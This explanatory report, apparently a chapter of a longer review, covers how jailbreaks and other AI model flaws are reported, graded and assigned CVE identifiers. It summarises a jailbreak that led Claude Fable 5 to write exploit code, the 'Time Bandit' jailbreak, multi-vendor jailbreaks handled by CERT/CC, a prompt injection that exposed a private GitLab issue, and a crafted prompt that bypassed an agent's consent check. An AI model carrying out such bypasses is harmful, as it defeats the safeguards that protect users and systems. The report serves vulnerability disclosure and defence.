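In June 2026, a disagreement about the severity of a reported flaw led to the suspension of a leading model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released it on June 9. Amazon researchers found a way to prompt it to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on June 12 that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the government lifted the controls on June 30.

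Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the finding was minor. In its tests, several less capable models identified the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, and the government had evidently taken the report more seriously. Anthropic also trained a new classifier, an automated filter for dangerous requests, and says it stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. The episode lasted less than three weeks. By Anthropic's own figures, a developer can quickly block at least one specific jailbreak, which counts against the argument that such reports give a company nothing to fix.

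Anthropic concluded that companies and governments need a common scale. It began work on the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early draft in July. Under the draft, each jailbreak is scored on four axes.

| Axis | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers further beyond the tools they already have |
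| Breadth | The same technique works for more kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into a working attack takes less effort and skill |
| Discoverability | Attackers can obtain the technique more easily |

The sum determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak that adds nothing to an attacker's existing tools is CJS-0 whatever its other qualities. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell then would have been serious, but one that did so today would score zero for capability gain because every scanner already detects the flaw.

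Graders may raise the final level above the calculated one, for example if no quick fix is available, but they may not lower it. This partly answers the complaint that severity is understated. However, developers still assign the scores on each axis, and scoring capability gain involves the same comparison with other models that Anthropic used to defend Fable 5. If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon finding would score at or near zero on that axis. That may well be correct, and Amazon took part in the drafting, but a company with a product at stake should not be the only one running the comparison.

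The discoverability score falls to zero when a trusted reporter keeps the technique confidential, which makes sense as a measure of risk because fewer attackers know about it. But a researcher who does this may receive a lower rating, and perhaps a slower response, than one who posts the same jailbreak online. Anthropic commits to immediate action only for the most severe class, where it will begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity.

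Flaw A fits the scale imperfectly. The scale measures breadth by the kinds of attack a technique makes possible, not by the number of companies whose models it affects, so a jailbreak scores no higher for working on five developers' models. Flaw B does not fit at all, because the scale covers only cybersecurity.

### Reporting jailbreaks without an NDA

Alongside the scale, Anthropic opened an unpaid HackerOne program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and said it was creating a team to monitor its main submission channels around the clock. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a jailbreak without an NDA, publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected companies.

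| Channel | Who may use it | Publishing the finding | Telling other companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty, 2025 | The public | With permission, which OpenAI aims to give within 90 days | Not before permission |
| Anthropic disclosure policy, 2025 | The public, except people in sanctioned countries | After written notice from Anthropic | Encouraged |
| Anthropic biological bounty, 2026 | Accepted applicants | Only with consent, even after a fix | Only with consent |
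| OpenAI biological bounty, 2026 | Accepted applicants | The NDA covers all findings | Not clearly allowed |
| Anthropic cyber program, 2026 | The public | After agreeing on the timing | Allowed |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic was more open about cyber jailbreaks because the government had pressured it, rather than because the risk was different. The timing supports them, but government pressure is not the only explanation. Security researchers expect to publish, and would probably have ignored a program that forbade it. Leaked instructions for a biological weapon are also harder to counter than a leaked hacking technique, since a software patch can't protect the people at risk. Neither point explains why the biological program bars participants from telling another developer about a shared jailbreak.

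Officials may now hear more about flaws, though from the company rather than the person who found them. Anthropic committed to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards for independent testing.

If flaw A worked on Fable 5 and unlocked help with hacking, its finder could now report it to Anthropic and, through OpenAI's unpaid form, to OpenAI on the same day, but neither company would pay her.

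## Report forms and the passing of reports between organisations

Whoever finds flaw A, the jailbreak that works on several companies' models, has to write a separate report for each company, because each has its own form. The common form from the March proposal existed as a prototype by the end of 2025, but nobody had set up the coordination center that the proposal called for. Two existing bodies did part of the center's intended work. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) sent some jailbreak reports to several developers, and the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association, let its member companies share information about flaws with each other.

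### Twelve reporting systems compared

To design the common form, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting problems with AI. They read ten of the forms between July and September 2025 and the other two in January 2026, so the results describe the end of 2025 fairly well.

Anthropic and Google ran one reporting system each, and OpenAI ran two, a security bounty on Bugcrowd and a public form for model behaviour. CERT/CC, CISA and MITRE also ran one each. MITRE's is part of ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The AI Incident Database, the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) and AIAAIC, a repository of AI incidents and controversies, are public collections. 0DIN is Mozilla's bug bounty platform for AI. The OECD's "form" is a reporting framework that some governments, such as the Dutch, use internally. The public cannot fill it in.

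Longpre and colleagues compared the systems' general features, such as whether a person could report anonymously and whether the operator had a process for sharing reports. They also checked each form for fields covering about 30 kinds of information, such as the model's name or the steps to reproduce the flaw. The table gives ranges because some fields appear only after certain answers.

| System | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports | Shares reports with others | Path to publication |
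|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (HackerOne) | 5 | 9–20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google (AI bounty) | 8–9 | 10–12 | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI (content form) | 6–9 | 12–15 | No | No | No |
| OpenAI (Bugcrowd) | 4 | 7 | No | Yes | Yes |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CISA | 18–20 | 28–45 | No | Yes | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | No | Yes | No |
| AVID | 6 | 13–19 | No | No | Yes |
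| 0DIN | 9 | 10 | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | Yes | No | Yes |
| AIAAIC | 9 | 10 | No | No | Yes |
| OECD framework | 7 | 29 | No | Yes | Yes |

Three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports, eight coordinate with other organisations and nine offer a path to publication. The forms also sort problems into different categories, so a recipient cannot easily translate a report from one system's categories into another's.

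The count of eight overstates how much the developers share reports. A system earned a "yes" if its operator had a process for sharing reports and a policy on coordinated disclosure, and three of the eight systems belong to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Yet Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models probably have the same flaw. For flaw A, then, the developers' "yes" entries are much weaker evidence of sharing than CERT/CC's.

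The count of three organisations that accept anonymous reports may already be too high. According to *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* (Ng, 2026), HackerOne, which hosts Anthropic's form, began requiring researchers to verify their identities in the third quarter of 2026. If the rule applies to Anthropic's form, only CERT/CC and the AI Incident Database still accept anonymous reports, and no developer in the survey does.

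MITRE told IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident sharing initiative* (2024) that it had deliberately limited the number of required fields on its form so that more people would submit, but the survey counted 15, more than in any other system except CISA's. In return, MITRE removes identifying details before it shares an incident, and it considers organisations that submit data for membership of the trusted group that receives it, according to SecurityWeek. This is of little use to the finder of flaw A, because MITRE collects incidents and nobody has yet used her jailbreak in an attack.

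### Filling in two forms for flaw A

Suppose someone who has found a jailbreak first reports it through CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*. The instructions call for the full product name, with "FooBar Router ABC1200" as the example, so she enters the name of one chatbot. The company does not show a version, so she writes "unknown", which the form allows. She describes the jailbreak in up to 20,000 characters, includes a working prompt, explains what access an attacker needs and attaches one file of up to 10 MB. She can use a pseudonym.

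The instructions let the reporter put several vulnerabilities on one form if they affect the same product, but Flaw A is a single vulnerability in several products. She can name the other chatbots in her description, but a coordinator has to read the description to find them. None of the instructions mention how often the flaw appears, so a jailbreak that works every time and one that works once in a hundred attempts can produce nearly identical reports.

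Next she goes to OpenAI's public content form, which accepts reports only about OpenAI's systems. The survey found that it covers eight kinds of information, fewer than any other reporting system. It has no question about whether the jailbreak is already public. According to Longpre and colleagues, only CERT/CC's and Google's forms include a question about public disclosure, although the people who receive reports consider it critical for deciding what to handle first. Unless she says so herself, OpenAI's staff will not learn that the prompt is circulating on social media or that it also works on Claude.

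Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know how the person reporting a flaw accessed the model. A person can use Claude on Anthropic's website, through its API or inside another company's product, such as the coding assistant Cursor, and the same prompt may produce different results in each. Most report forms ask only for the model's name or leave the access details to a free-text box.

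After two forms, the finder has told one coordinator and one developer. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that a researcher who wanted to warn a dozen organisations might need a day or more. This is a guess, but the survey's counts of form fields make it believable.

### How FLARE-AI works

FLARE-AI, the form that Longpre and colleagues built, begins by asking whether harm has already occurred, whether malicious use is possible, and whether the flaw involves child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic. If the reporter answers yes to the last question, the form stops the report and directs them to the appropriate authorities, because possessing or sending the evidence can be a crime. Of the 12 systems in the survey, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on such cases.

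The form uses the answers about harm and bad intent to sort all other reports into four types: vulnerability, hazard, incident and security incident (an attack that has already caused harm). Reporters then see only the questions for their type of report, so a patient reporting flaw B, the chatbot's dangerous medical advice, does not have to describe an attacker's methods.

Longpre and colleagues list six required fields:

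- an identifier for the reporter, although contact details are optional
- the AI system
- the type of flaw
- a description
- the kinds of impact
- the time

The full form has up to 30 fields. Optional fields include steps to reproduce the flaw, a session identifier that lets the developer find the conversation in its logs, and publication plans. The tool also shows the usage policies of the system the reporter selects, so the reporter can identify the rule that the model's behaviour breaks.

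Measurements of how often the flaw occurs are optional too. This is weaker than the March 2025 plan, in which Longpre and Appel recommended such measurements for any flaw in a model's outputs. The change suits patients, few of whom will ask a chatbot 500 questions before reporting a flaw. But a developer may then receive a report of flaw B that consists of one bad answer. The judges at the DEF CON trial sent back reports of this kind, and Google's staff struggled to reproduce them.

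Each piece of information in the finished report file has a fixed label, so software can read the report without anyone retyping it. A developer could collect every report about one of its models, or a database could count reports by type of harm. A second version of the file, in a format called JSON-LD, links the labels to shared definitions, so software can check that two organisations use "AI system" in the same sense. The tool can convert reports into the formats that CERT/CC, CISA and AVID use.

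A standard form cannot guarantee consistent answers. The paper includes a sample report in which someone uses features of OpenAI's programming interface to work out the last layer of a model's weights. The sample classifies the finding as both malicious use and a real-world incident, although it reads like a researcher's account of a successful test. Another reporter might reasonably answer that no harm had occurred and file it as a vulnerability. That report would contain different questions and might go to different recipients.

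In the last step, FLARE-AI suggests recipients for the report. If the user has tagged models from four companies, it selects those four, along with suitable coordinators and databases. The user can change the selection, send the report, or download it and handle everything themselves. FLARE-AI does not keep a central copy of reports.

### Who receives a FLARE-AI report

Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Fourteen were academics and nine came from AI developers (Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI). The others included staff of CERT/CC, CISA, MITRE, the Frontier Model Forum, incident databases and bug bounty platforms. None came from Microsoft, Amazon or xAI, and most of the organisations were North American or European.

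Security researchers tested prototypes of the form by reporting flaws they had found. They wanted fewer questions and the people who receive reports wanted more, so the form has a short required section and a long optional one. The designers renamed the "policy violations" field "potential policy violations" because the original name implied that the reporter was admitting wrongdoing. They also split severity into harm to an individual and harm to society, after academics pointed out that subtle misinformation can look minor in one conversation but be severe across millions.

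Advising on a form is a much smaller commitment than agreeing to receive reports through it. The paper names eight organisations that worked on the tool (CERT/CC, MITRE, the AI Incident Database, Hugging Face, the OECD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) and says that several of them have committed to connect to it. It describes sending reports as a working feature. Zhu and colleagues were more cautious when they launched the tool on July 1, 2026. They called it a demo, said it delivered reports only to "a few organizations" that had agreed, and did not name them.

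CERT/CC is the clearest example of an organisation committed to receiving these reports. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that FLARE-AI reports can go into VINCE, CERT/CC's case management system. Staff there review each report and, if they think it is warranted, contact the developers and companies affected. CERT/CC's endorsement is not fully independent, since two people from CERT/CC co-wrote the paper and one of them wrote the connection to VINCE. No similar public account exists for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the finder of flaw A should not assume that a report sent through the tool has reached them.

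It is also not yet clear how much people use it. Neither the launch post nor the university's article gives the number of reports filed, delivered or acted on. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave said the project was at an early stage and depended on developers choosing to take part.

The standard report that researchers proposed was therefore not in use at the end of 2025, when the only shared AI form was a prototype. In 2026 a shared form became available to anyone, but only alongside the existing forms, and no developer is known to have replaced its own form with it.

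### How CERT/CC handled jailbreaks

CERT/CC was sending reports of AI flaws to several companies before FLARE-AI existed. According to CERT/CC's *Case Handling*, a reporter who uses its own form receives a tracking number, and the report stays pending while coordinators decide whether to take the case. They usually respond within 24 to 48 hours. Under CERT/CC's *Request Guidelines*, they may decline a report or choose not to publish it, especially if they consider it a low priority. If they accept it, they bring the reporter and the vendors into a shared discussion in VINCE. CERT/CC generally aims to publish 45 days after it first tries to contact a vendor, with some room for negotiation.

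In an early jailbreak case involving a single company, CERT/CC told OpenAI on December 16, 2024 about "Time Bandit", a method that got ChatGPT to answer forbidden questions by confusing it about the historical period under discussion. CERT/CC reproduced the jailbreak several times. It published *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) 45 days after telling OpenAI, and the report says that OpenAI had mitigated the problem.

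The next case was a real example of flaw A. Two people had each reported a jailbreak that worked on several chatbots with almost identical wording. CERT/CC published both on April 25, 2025, in *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*. One affected ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral's service. The other affected all of these except Meta AI.

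CERT/CC did the job that the proposals describe for a center. It contacted the developers and gave them time before telling the public, so neither finder had to approach eight companies alone. It cannot have been carrying out the researchers' plan for a center, because it began on March 6, 2025, the same month they published that plan.

The case also shows that the process can be uneven when a coordinator has no power over vendors. The notice records when CERT/CC contacted each company.

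| Company | First contact in 2025 | Days before publication | Statement in its entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral, OpenAI | March 6 | 50 | None |
| DeepSeek | March 6 | 50 | Yes |
| Meta | March 18 | 38 | None |
| X | April 8 | 17 | None |

Microsoft has no entry, although the notice lists Copilot as affected. DeepSeek's entry marks the company as not affected by the first jailbreak, which contradicts the notice's main text. In its statement, DeepSeek described the finding as a traditional jailbreak rather than a vulnerability in the system's architecture. Many developers had made a similar distinction when they excluded jailbreaks from their bounties.

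The notice says that various vendors have provided statements and altered their services, but it does not say which. The missing statements do not prove that those companies ignored the report, because OpenAI's entry in the Time Bandit notice is also blank even though that notice quotes an OpenAI spokesperson. The entries probably record only what a vendor files in VINCE. Even so, a reader cannot tell from the notice whether a particular chatbot still had the flaw on April 25.

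CERT/CC judged the two jailbreaks low in severity on their own, but said the risk was higher because they affected so many services. That reasoning favours flaw A, whereas Anthropic's 2026 scale for cyber jailbreaks leaves out the number of affected developers.

Most of CERT/CC's other AI work that year was closer to its usual business. It published notices about PandasAI, a data tool in which a planted instruction could run an attacker's code, and about flaws in PyTorch Lightning, a library for training models. In November it published *Lack of Sufficient Guardrails Lead to Excessive Agency* (2025), about a service for building voice agents that attackers could use for large phishing campaigns. All these cases involve a possible attacker. Flaw B involves no attacker, and the survey lists CERT/CC's scope as vulnerabilities only, so a report about bad medical advice would probably not become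 a case.

Vendors without a VINCE account cannot see the reports that CERT/CC shares through VINCE (CERT/CC explains), which could leave out small firms that build on someone else's model. CERT/CC also tells reporters in its guidelines to check whether a non-disclosure agreement prevents them from submitting. Such an agreement may well prevent participants in Anthropic's and OpenAI's biological bounties from doing so.

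CISA and CERT/CC, the two agencies FLARE-AI's users are most likely to want to report to, are moving to separate reporting platforms. CISA set September 17, 2026, as the launch date for its own platform, VINCE-NT. After November 17, anyone who wants CISA to act on a vulnerability must report it there. CERT/CC is keeping the older system, VINCE, so a FLARE-AI report that arrives there will need a separate route to CISA.

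### Sharing inside the Frontier Model Forum

Developers can also report flaws to each other directly. On March 28, 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its member companies had signed an agreement to share information on flaws in models, such as jailbreaks; threats, such as a group trying to break into a model; and capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, sharing is voluntary and concerns risks to national security and public safety. Before the agreement, the Forum had helped notify researchers at other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks.

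The Forum reported in February 2026 that members had used the agreement to share security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that the arrangement protected intellectual property and complied with antitrust law (Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*). The update gives no figures, so readers cannot tell how often members share information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much companies use the channel. That seems a modest request, since a yearly total would not help an attacker.

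Many people affected by a flaw are outside the agreement. The Forum had six members when Wang and colleagues scored the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Of the companies in CERT/CC's April 2025 notice, DeepSeek, Mistral and X were not members. Outside researchers, app makers and the public are not parties to the agreement either. In February 2026, the Forum said it planned to pilot sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, described the channel as private in written testimony for a hearing in June (Meserole, 2026).

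Whether the agreement covers flaw A depends on what the flaw unlocks. It covers a flaw that produces instructions for a nerve agent, but probably not one that produces convincing fraud emails. It does not cover flaw B, because bad medical advice is not the sort of threat to public safety that the Forum has in mind, however many people receive it.

The terms of Anthropic's biological bounty stop participants from telling OpenAI about a shared jailbreak, but they leave Anthropic free to pass it on through the Forum. Anthropic would have no obligation to do so, and the finder would have no way to check whether it had.

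Membership rules exist because companies are more willing to hand over a working jailbreak when they know who will receive it, and because they worry about the legal consequences. The Forum's May 2026 brief calls for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage sharing (Frontier Model Forum (2026)). The request is reasonable, but these protections would help companies share with each other and with governments, and would do little for outsiders who find flaws.

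By the end of 2025, CERT/CC and the Forum had together put a weaker version of the routing proposal into practice. A flaw could reach several developers if a coordinator took up the case or a company chose to share it, but no one had to pass it on.

### What a coordination center would add

A coordination center would be open to outsiders, as CERT/CC is, and in direct contact with developers, as the Forum is. One of the two main versions of the idea, a March 2025 plan, was for a center that would take reports of all kinds of flaws. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed the other, a clearinghouse for jailbreaks with a similar role but more control over what happens to a report.

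| | CERT/CC | Frontier Model Forum | Center proposed in 2025 | Clearinghouse proposed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Anyone | Member companies | Anyone | Anyone who passes an identity check |
| Flaws | Security vulnerabilities, including some jailbreaks | Risks to national security and public safety | All, including those with no attacker | Jailbreaks |
| Who grades them | CERT/CC | No common grade | Not settled | The clearinghouse, with outside experts |
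| Public information | A notice for each published case | General updates | Reports, after a delay | Findings after a fix, and statistics |

The clearinghouse would grade every jailbreak against the same rubric, then notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies on the same day. X and OpenAI would have had the same time to prepare, instead of 17 and 50 days respectively. Participating developers would fund a common bounty, so the finder of flaw A would earn one reward without having to choose which company to approach. The clearinghouse would also publish how often jailbreaks occur in each model, how severe they are and how long each developer takes to fix them. Nobody publishes those figures now. A government could use them to compare companies without relying on the companies' own accounts.

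The 2026 version is the stronger plan for flaw A but does nothing for flaw B. The 2025 center would accept a report of flaw B and send it to the developer and to the makers of health apps that use the model. The 2026 version also checks reporters' identities, whereas the 2025 plan called for developers to accept anonymous reports. Identity checks make sense for reports about chemical weapon recipes but would needlessly put off a worried patient. A center that handled both kinds of flaw would need a separate way to report each.

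Critics of a center that handles flaw reports, including some of its supporters, name several risks. One is that a central store of reports would attract attackers. FLARE-AI avoids this risk, but a center cannot easily do so because it has to hold reports while it grades them and waits for fixes. Under the FLARE-AI design, developers would receive the full details, and incident databases would receive only what is safe to publish. A center could limit the damage from a leak by sharing reports in the same way.

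Volume may be a bigger practical problem. In 2026 Apple limited how many bug reports a researcher could submit, after AI tools had filled its inbox with reports of imaginary flaws. Bynario, an Italian startup, then found a serious flaw in macOS but could not report it because Apple had blocked it from submitting more, according to The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported*. Ng reports that HackerOne's report volume rose 22% in the third quarter of 2026. A center that accepted reports from anyone about any model would face the same flood with fewer staff than Apple. Machine-readable reports would help it spot duplicates, but they are also very easy to generate automatically.

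Longpre and colleagues are concerned that small developers may struggle to connect their systems to a stream of standardized reports, which large companies can afford to do. They also raise the problem of who decides what counts as a flaw. A list of harms reflects its makers' views about how AI should behave, so a developer could dispute a category as well as a particular report.

The lack of authority is the hardest problem to solve through design. Specialists quoted in *La herramienta que las tecnológicas no quieren que conozcas*, from the Argentine outlet El Destape, warned that FLARE-AI would need the backing of bodies with enough standing to validate reports. CERT/CC has that standing with software companies after almost four decades, but six of the seven AI companies it contacted in 2025 still have no statement in their entries. A new centre could publish flaws when a developer failed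 to respond, as CERT/CC does, but publication is a weaker threat for jailbreaks than for software bugs. Customers who learn of a bug can install a patch or stop using the product, whereas a published jailbreak mostly helps people who want to misuse the model.

More than one organisation now wants to be the hub. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation announced SAFE, a platform for sharing AI incidents and near misses (Antipov, 2026, *Linux Foundation представила SAFE*), and US federal initiatives call for a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity. If each has its own form, the finder of flaw A will again have to fill in several. The Forum has said that it wants compatible frameworks as these channels appear, and FLARE-AI's converters could translate between them if each hub agrees to accept the result.

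## Whether CVE and other vulnerability databases record AI model flaws

Flaw A, the jailbreak that works on several companies' models, has no shared identifier that its finder could give to each company. Software flaws get theirs from the CVE catalogue, so a vendor, a customer and a security scanner can all use a number such as CVE-2024-3303 to refer to the same flaw. The catalogue lists many flaws in AI products, but its rules exclude most unwanted behaviour by the models themselves. Some smaller databases accept such behaviour, but they have less influence on what developers do about it.

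### How a flaw gets a CVE identifier

CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign the identifiers. They include software makers, open-source projects, bug bounty platforms, researchers and national response teams. The CVE Program's *CVE Technical Workshop Meeting Notes 2025* (2025) lists 480 CNAs, and Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* (2026) reports more than 530 by the summer of 2026. Each CNA publishes its scope, which for a software maker is normally its own products. Organisations called Roots supervise groups of CNAs, and a CNA of last resort can assign an identifier when no other CNA will. MITRE is both a Root and a CNA of last resort.

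The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2025) took effect on May 14 and were in force at the end of 2025. They define a vulnerability as "an instance of one or more weaknesses in a Product that can ...", with a negative effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability. After a semicolon, the definition also refers to conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". This could be a restatement of the first half or a separate test, and the choice matters for jailbreaks. Under the rules, behaviour with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability.

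The CVE rules cover hosted services as well as products that customers install, so a chatbot can qualify. They provide a special tag for records in which every affected product exists only as a hosted service. Each record must identify at least one affected product by details such as its supplier, name, version or date, so a date can be used when a hosted model has no public version number.

The maker of the product usually gets the first chance to assign an identifier. If a flaw is already public and the maker declines, fails to answer within 72 hours or has announced in advance that it will not assign one, a Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If one does, the Root has another CNA assign the identifier. If the flaw is not yet public, a researcher whose request the maker has refused must use the dispute process.

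Anyone may dispute a decision to assign or refuse a CVE ID, or the contents of a record. The parties should try to settle the matter themselves before starting a formal dispute. A CNA can keep a record in the catalogue, mark it as disputed and explain why. Some disputes are never resolved. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for October 1, some people wanted a group with several perspectives to make final decisions, while others preferred to show both sides and let users judge the risk to their own systems.

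When a CNA still cannot decide whether an issue is a vulnerability after a good-faith effort, it should assign an identifier so that people can at least discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue. This default favours finders, but only when the CNA is in doubt.

### AI companies that assign their own identifiers

A developer's own policy matters a great deal because the developer decides first whether a flaw in its product gets a CVE identifier. OpenAI is a CVE Numbering Authority for its products. Its policy, published on November 20 (OpenAI, 2025), places jailbreaks, hallucinations and "policy bypasses" out of scope and encourages people to report them through other channels. OpenAI generally assigns identifiers for flaws in software it distributes, but not for flaws on its own servers. The flaw must also be exploitable and important.

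Under OpenAI's policy, a bug that let one ChatGPT user read another's conversations might never get a CVE identifier, even though it would clearly breach confidentiality. The reason is probably that customers would have nothing to install, but the policy is hard to reconcile with a rule that forbids CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) to use the type of technology "as the sole basis for determining assignment". The rule's examples include cloud services and AI.

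Anthropic publishes security advisories on GitHub for Claude Code, its coding tool, and the flaws they describe have CVE identifiers. GitHub is a CNA, an organization authorized to assign CVE identifiers, so these may have come from GitHub rather than Anthropic. *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story*, a post by the security company Expel, counts 50 CVEs associated with Claude.

Outside specialists can also become CNAs. HiddenLayer, which sells security services for AI, has announced that it is one, but it would still have to let OpenAI decide first whether to assign a CVE ID to a flaw in an OpenAI product.

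AI companies are also becoming more involved with CVE by finding flaws in other people's software. CISA wants them to play a larger part in the program, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). The CVE Program has drawn up criteria for a pilot in which frontier AI researchers would act as CNAs. Every public disclosure that meets the criteria should get an identifier regardless of severity, which is a broader standard than OpenAI applies to its own products. The pilot covers bugs that AI researchers discover and does not extend the catalogue to the behaviour of their models.

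### Four cases under the rules

A *code flaw in AI software* is easy to record in CVE. Expel lists CVE-2025-54795, a flaw in Claude Code that let an attacker inject commands, which Anthropic fixed in version 1.0.20. It qualified for an entry as a flaw in any other software would, because it was exploitable and users needed to update the tool.

*Prompt injection* also qualifies when it breaks a security boundary. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, republishes the record for CVE-2024-3303, a flaw in GitLab's software for managing code. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, an entry in a project's task tracker. The record, published in February 2025, lists the affected and fixed versions. The flaw qualifies because it let someone obtain confidential information they had no right to, even though the attacker's tool was text written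 for a language model.

A case from August 2026 looks more like a jailbreak. GCVE, another public vulnerability database, lists CVE-2026-78379, a flaw in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools. The software asks a person for consent before an agent runs certain code. A crafted prompt could bypass that check and let an attacker run any Python code on the machine hosting the agent. The prompt defeated a safeguard, as a jailbreak does, but this safeguard controlled access to a computer.

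*Flaw A* is the contested case. Its finder can make several chatbots give forbidden answers, but in her own session she does not read anyone else's data, alter a system or take a service down, so the flaw fails the first half of the definition. It comes closer to meeting the second half, because a developer that trains its model to refuse certain requests has a policy, and the jailbreak allows people to violate it. But it is unclear whether a rule about content is a *security* policy. OpenAI classes such problems as model safety issues.

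Another rule that counts against flaw A is that CNAs should not treat a way around detection as a vulnerability unless, for example, the product "explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails to do so". Developers use automated filters to catch dangerous requests, but they rarely promise to catch every version of one. The rule may not apply to a model's trained refusals, which are not obviously a form of detection.

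If the finder published flaw A, OpenAI's announced exclusion of jailbreaks would arguably oblige a Root to decide whether the flaw was a vulnerability. The Root might rule in her favor, but she would already have given attackers a working method. If she kept the flaw private, she would have to dispute OpenAI's refusal. A participant in a biological bounty would have a further problem, because CNAs must not assign identifiers to flaws that nobody intends to disclose publicly, and the bounty's confidentiality terms may prevent disclosure.

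*Flaw B*, the chatbot's tendency to give dangerous medical advice, does not get an identifier, regardless of how many patients are harmed, because the rules exclude behaviour with no security impact. A wrong dosage can hurt a patient, but nobody exploits a weakness or gains access to a system.

| Case | CVE identifier | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Command injection in Claude Code | Yes | Exploitable flaw with a security impact |
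| Prompt injection that reveals a private GitLab issue | Yes | Breach of confidentiality |
| Flaw A | Unlikely | Whether a content rule is a security policy, and the maker's first decision |
| Flaw B | No | No exploitation and no security impact |

Even if every developer agreed to assign CVE identifiers to a flaw found in several AI models, the flaw would probably not get a single shared identifier. Products that share vulnerable code share one identifier, so thirty manufacturers using the same faulty unpacking library would all refer to the same number. Products that do not share code should get separate identifiers, and so should products for which the CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) is unsure whether the code is shared. Five separately trained models with the same weakness would therefore have five records. The CNAs could explain the connection in each record but would not have to.

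### What changed in the 2026 rules

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) took effect on August 25, 2026. The revised rule on detection weakens the case for recording flaw A. CNAs should no longer count a way around "inherently imperfect detection or exploit mitigation techniques" as a vulnerability unless, for example, the technique is "fundamentally ineffective" or its implementation contains a specific vulnerability. Google comes close to calling jailbreak safeguards inherently imperfect when it says that stopping every jailbreak may be infeasible. A finder could reply that a universal jailbreak shows a safeguard to be fundamentally ineffective, which is a reasonable argument if the method works on nearly every question but a weak one if it works only now and then.

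Another change helps people who find ordinary security flaws in AI products. Under the 2025 rules, if a maker acknowledged an unpublished flaw but declined to give it a CVE number, the researcher had to go through dispute resolution. Since August, the researcher can ask a CNA of last resort to assign the number. This matters for flaws on OpenAI's servers, because OpenAI may acknowledge a flaw there and still decline to number it.

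CNAs must also offer a way to request an identifier without accepting terms that restrict the steps needed to get a record published. A company that doesn't offer this loses its right to decide first whether to assign one. The rule would presumably apply to a company that accepts requests only through a bounty program with a strict non-disclosure clause. The change could leave finders less constrained by confidentiality terms, but only for flaws that meet the definition of a vulnerability.

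### The AI working group and the list of weakness types

According to *No CVE, No Problem*, a post by the security company Zafran, the CVE Program has been trying to clarify its position on AI since at least August 2024, when it formed an AI working group. The group asked its members which cases they would give an identifier and got "surprisingly mixed results", according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2025) for January 22. If specialists who know the rules disagree about particular cases, two companies can easily reach different decisions in good faith. The group was also trying to agree on the meanings of "model", "system", "architecture" and "parameters".

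According to an earlier set of the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, the board agreed to explain the group's findings in a blog post before issuing formal guidance, partly so that the guidance would not surprise people. By October 2025 the group had a draft playbook for organisations that release products with AI in them. It concentrated on prompt injection and on deserialization bugs, where loading a model file can run code hidden inside it. The group emphasised that most problems arise in applications rather than in models. The board was still discussing whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post, so CNAs were working without it late in the year. None of the main changes listed in the 2026 rules is specific to AI.

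The CVE catalogue has a companion list, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which describes types of mistakes that many products can contain. CNAs use CWE entries to classify the flaws they record in particular products.

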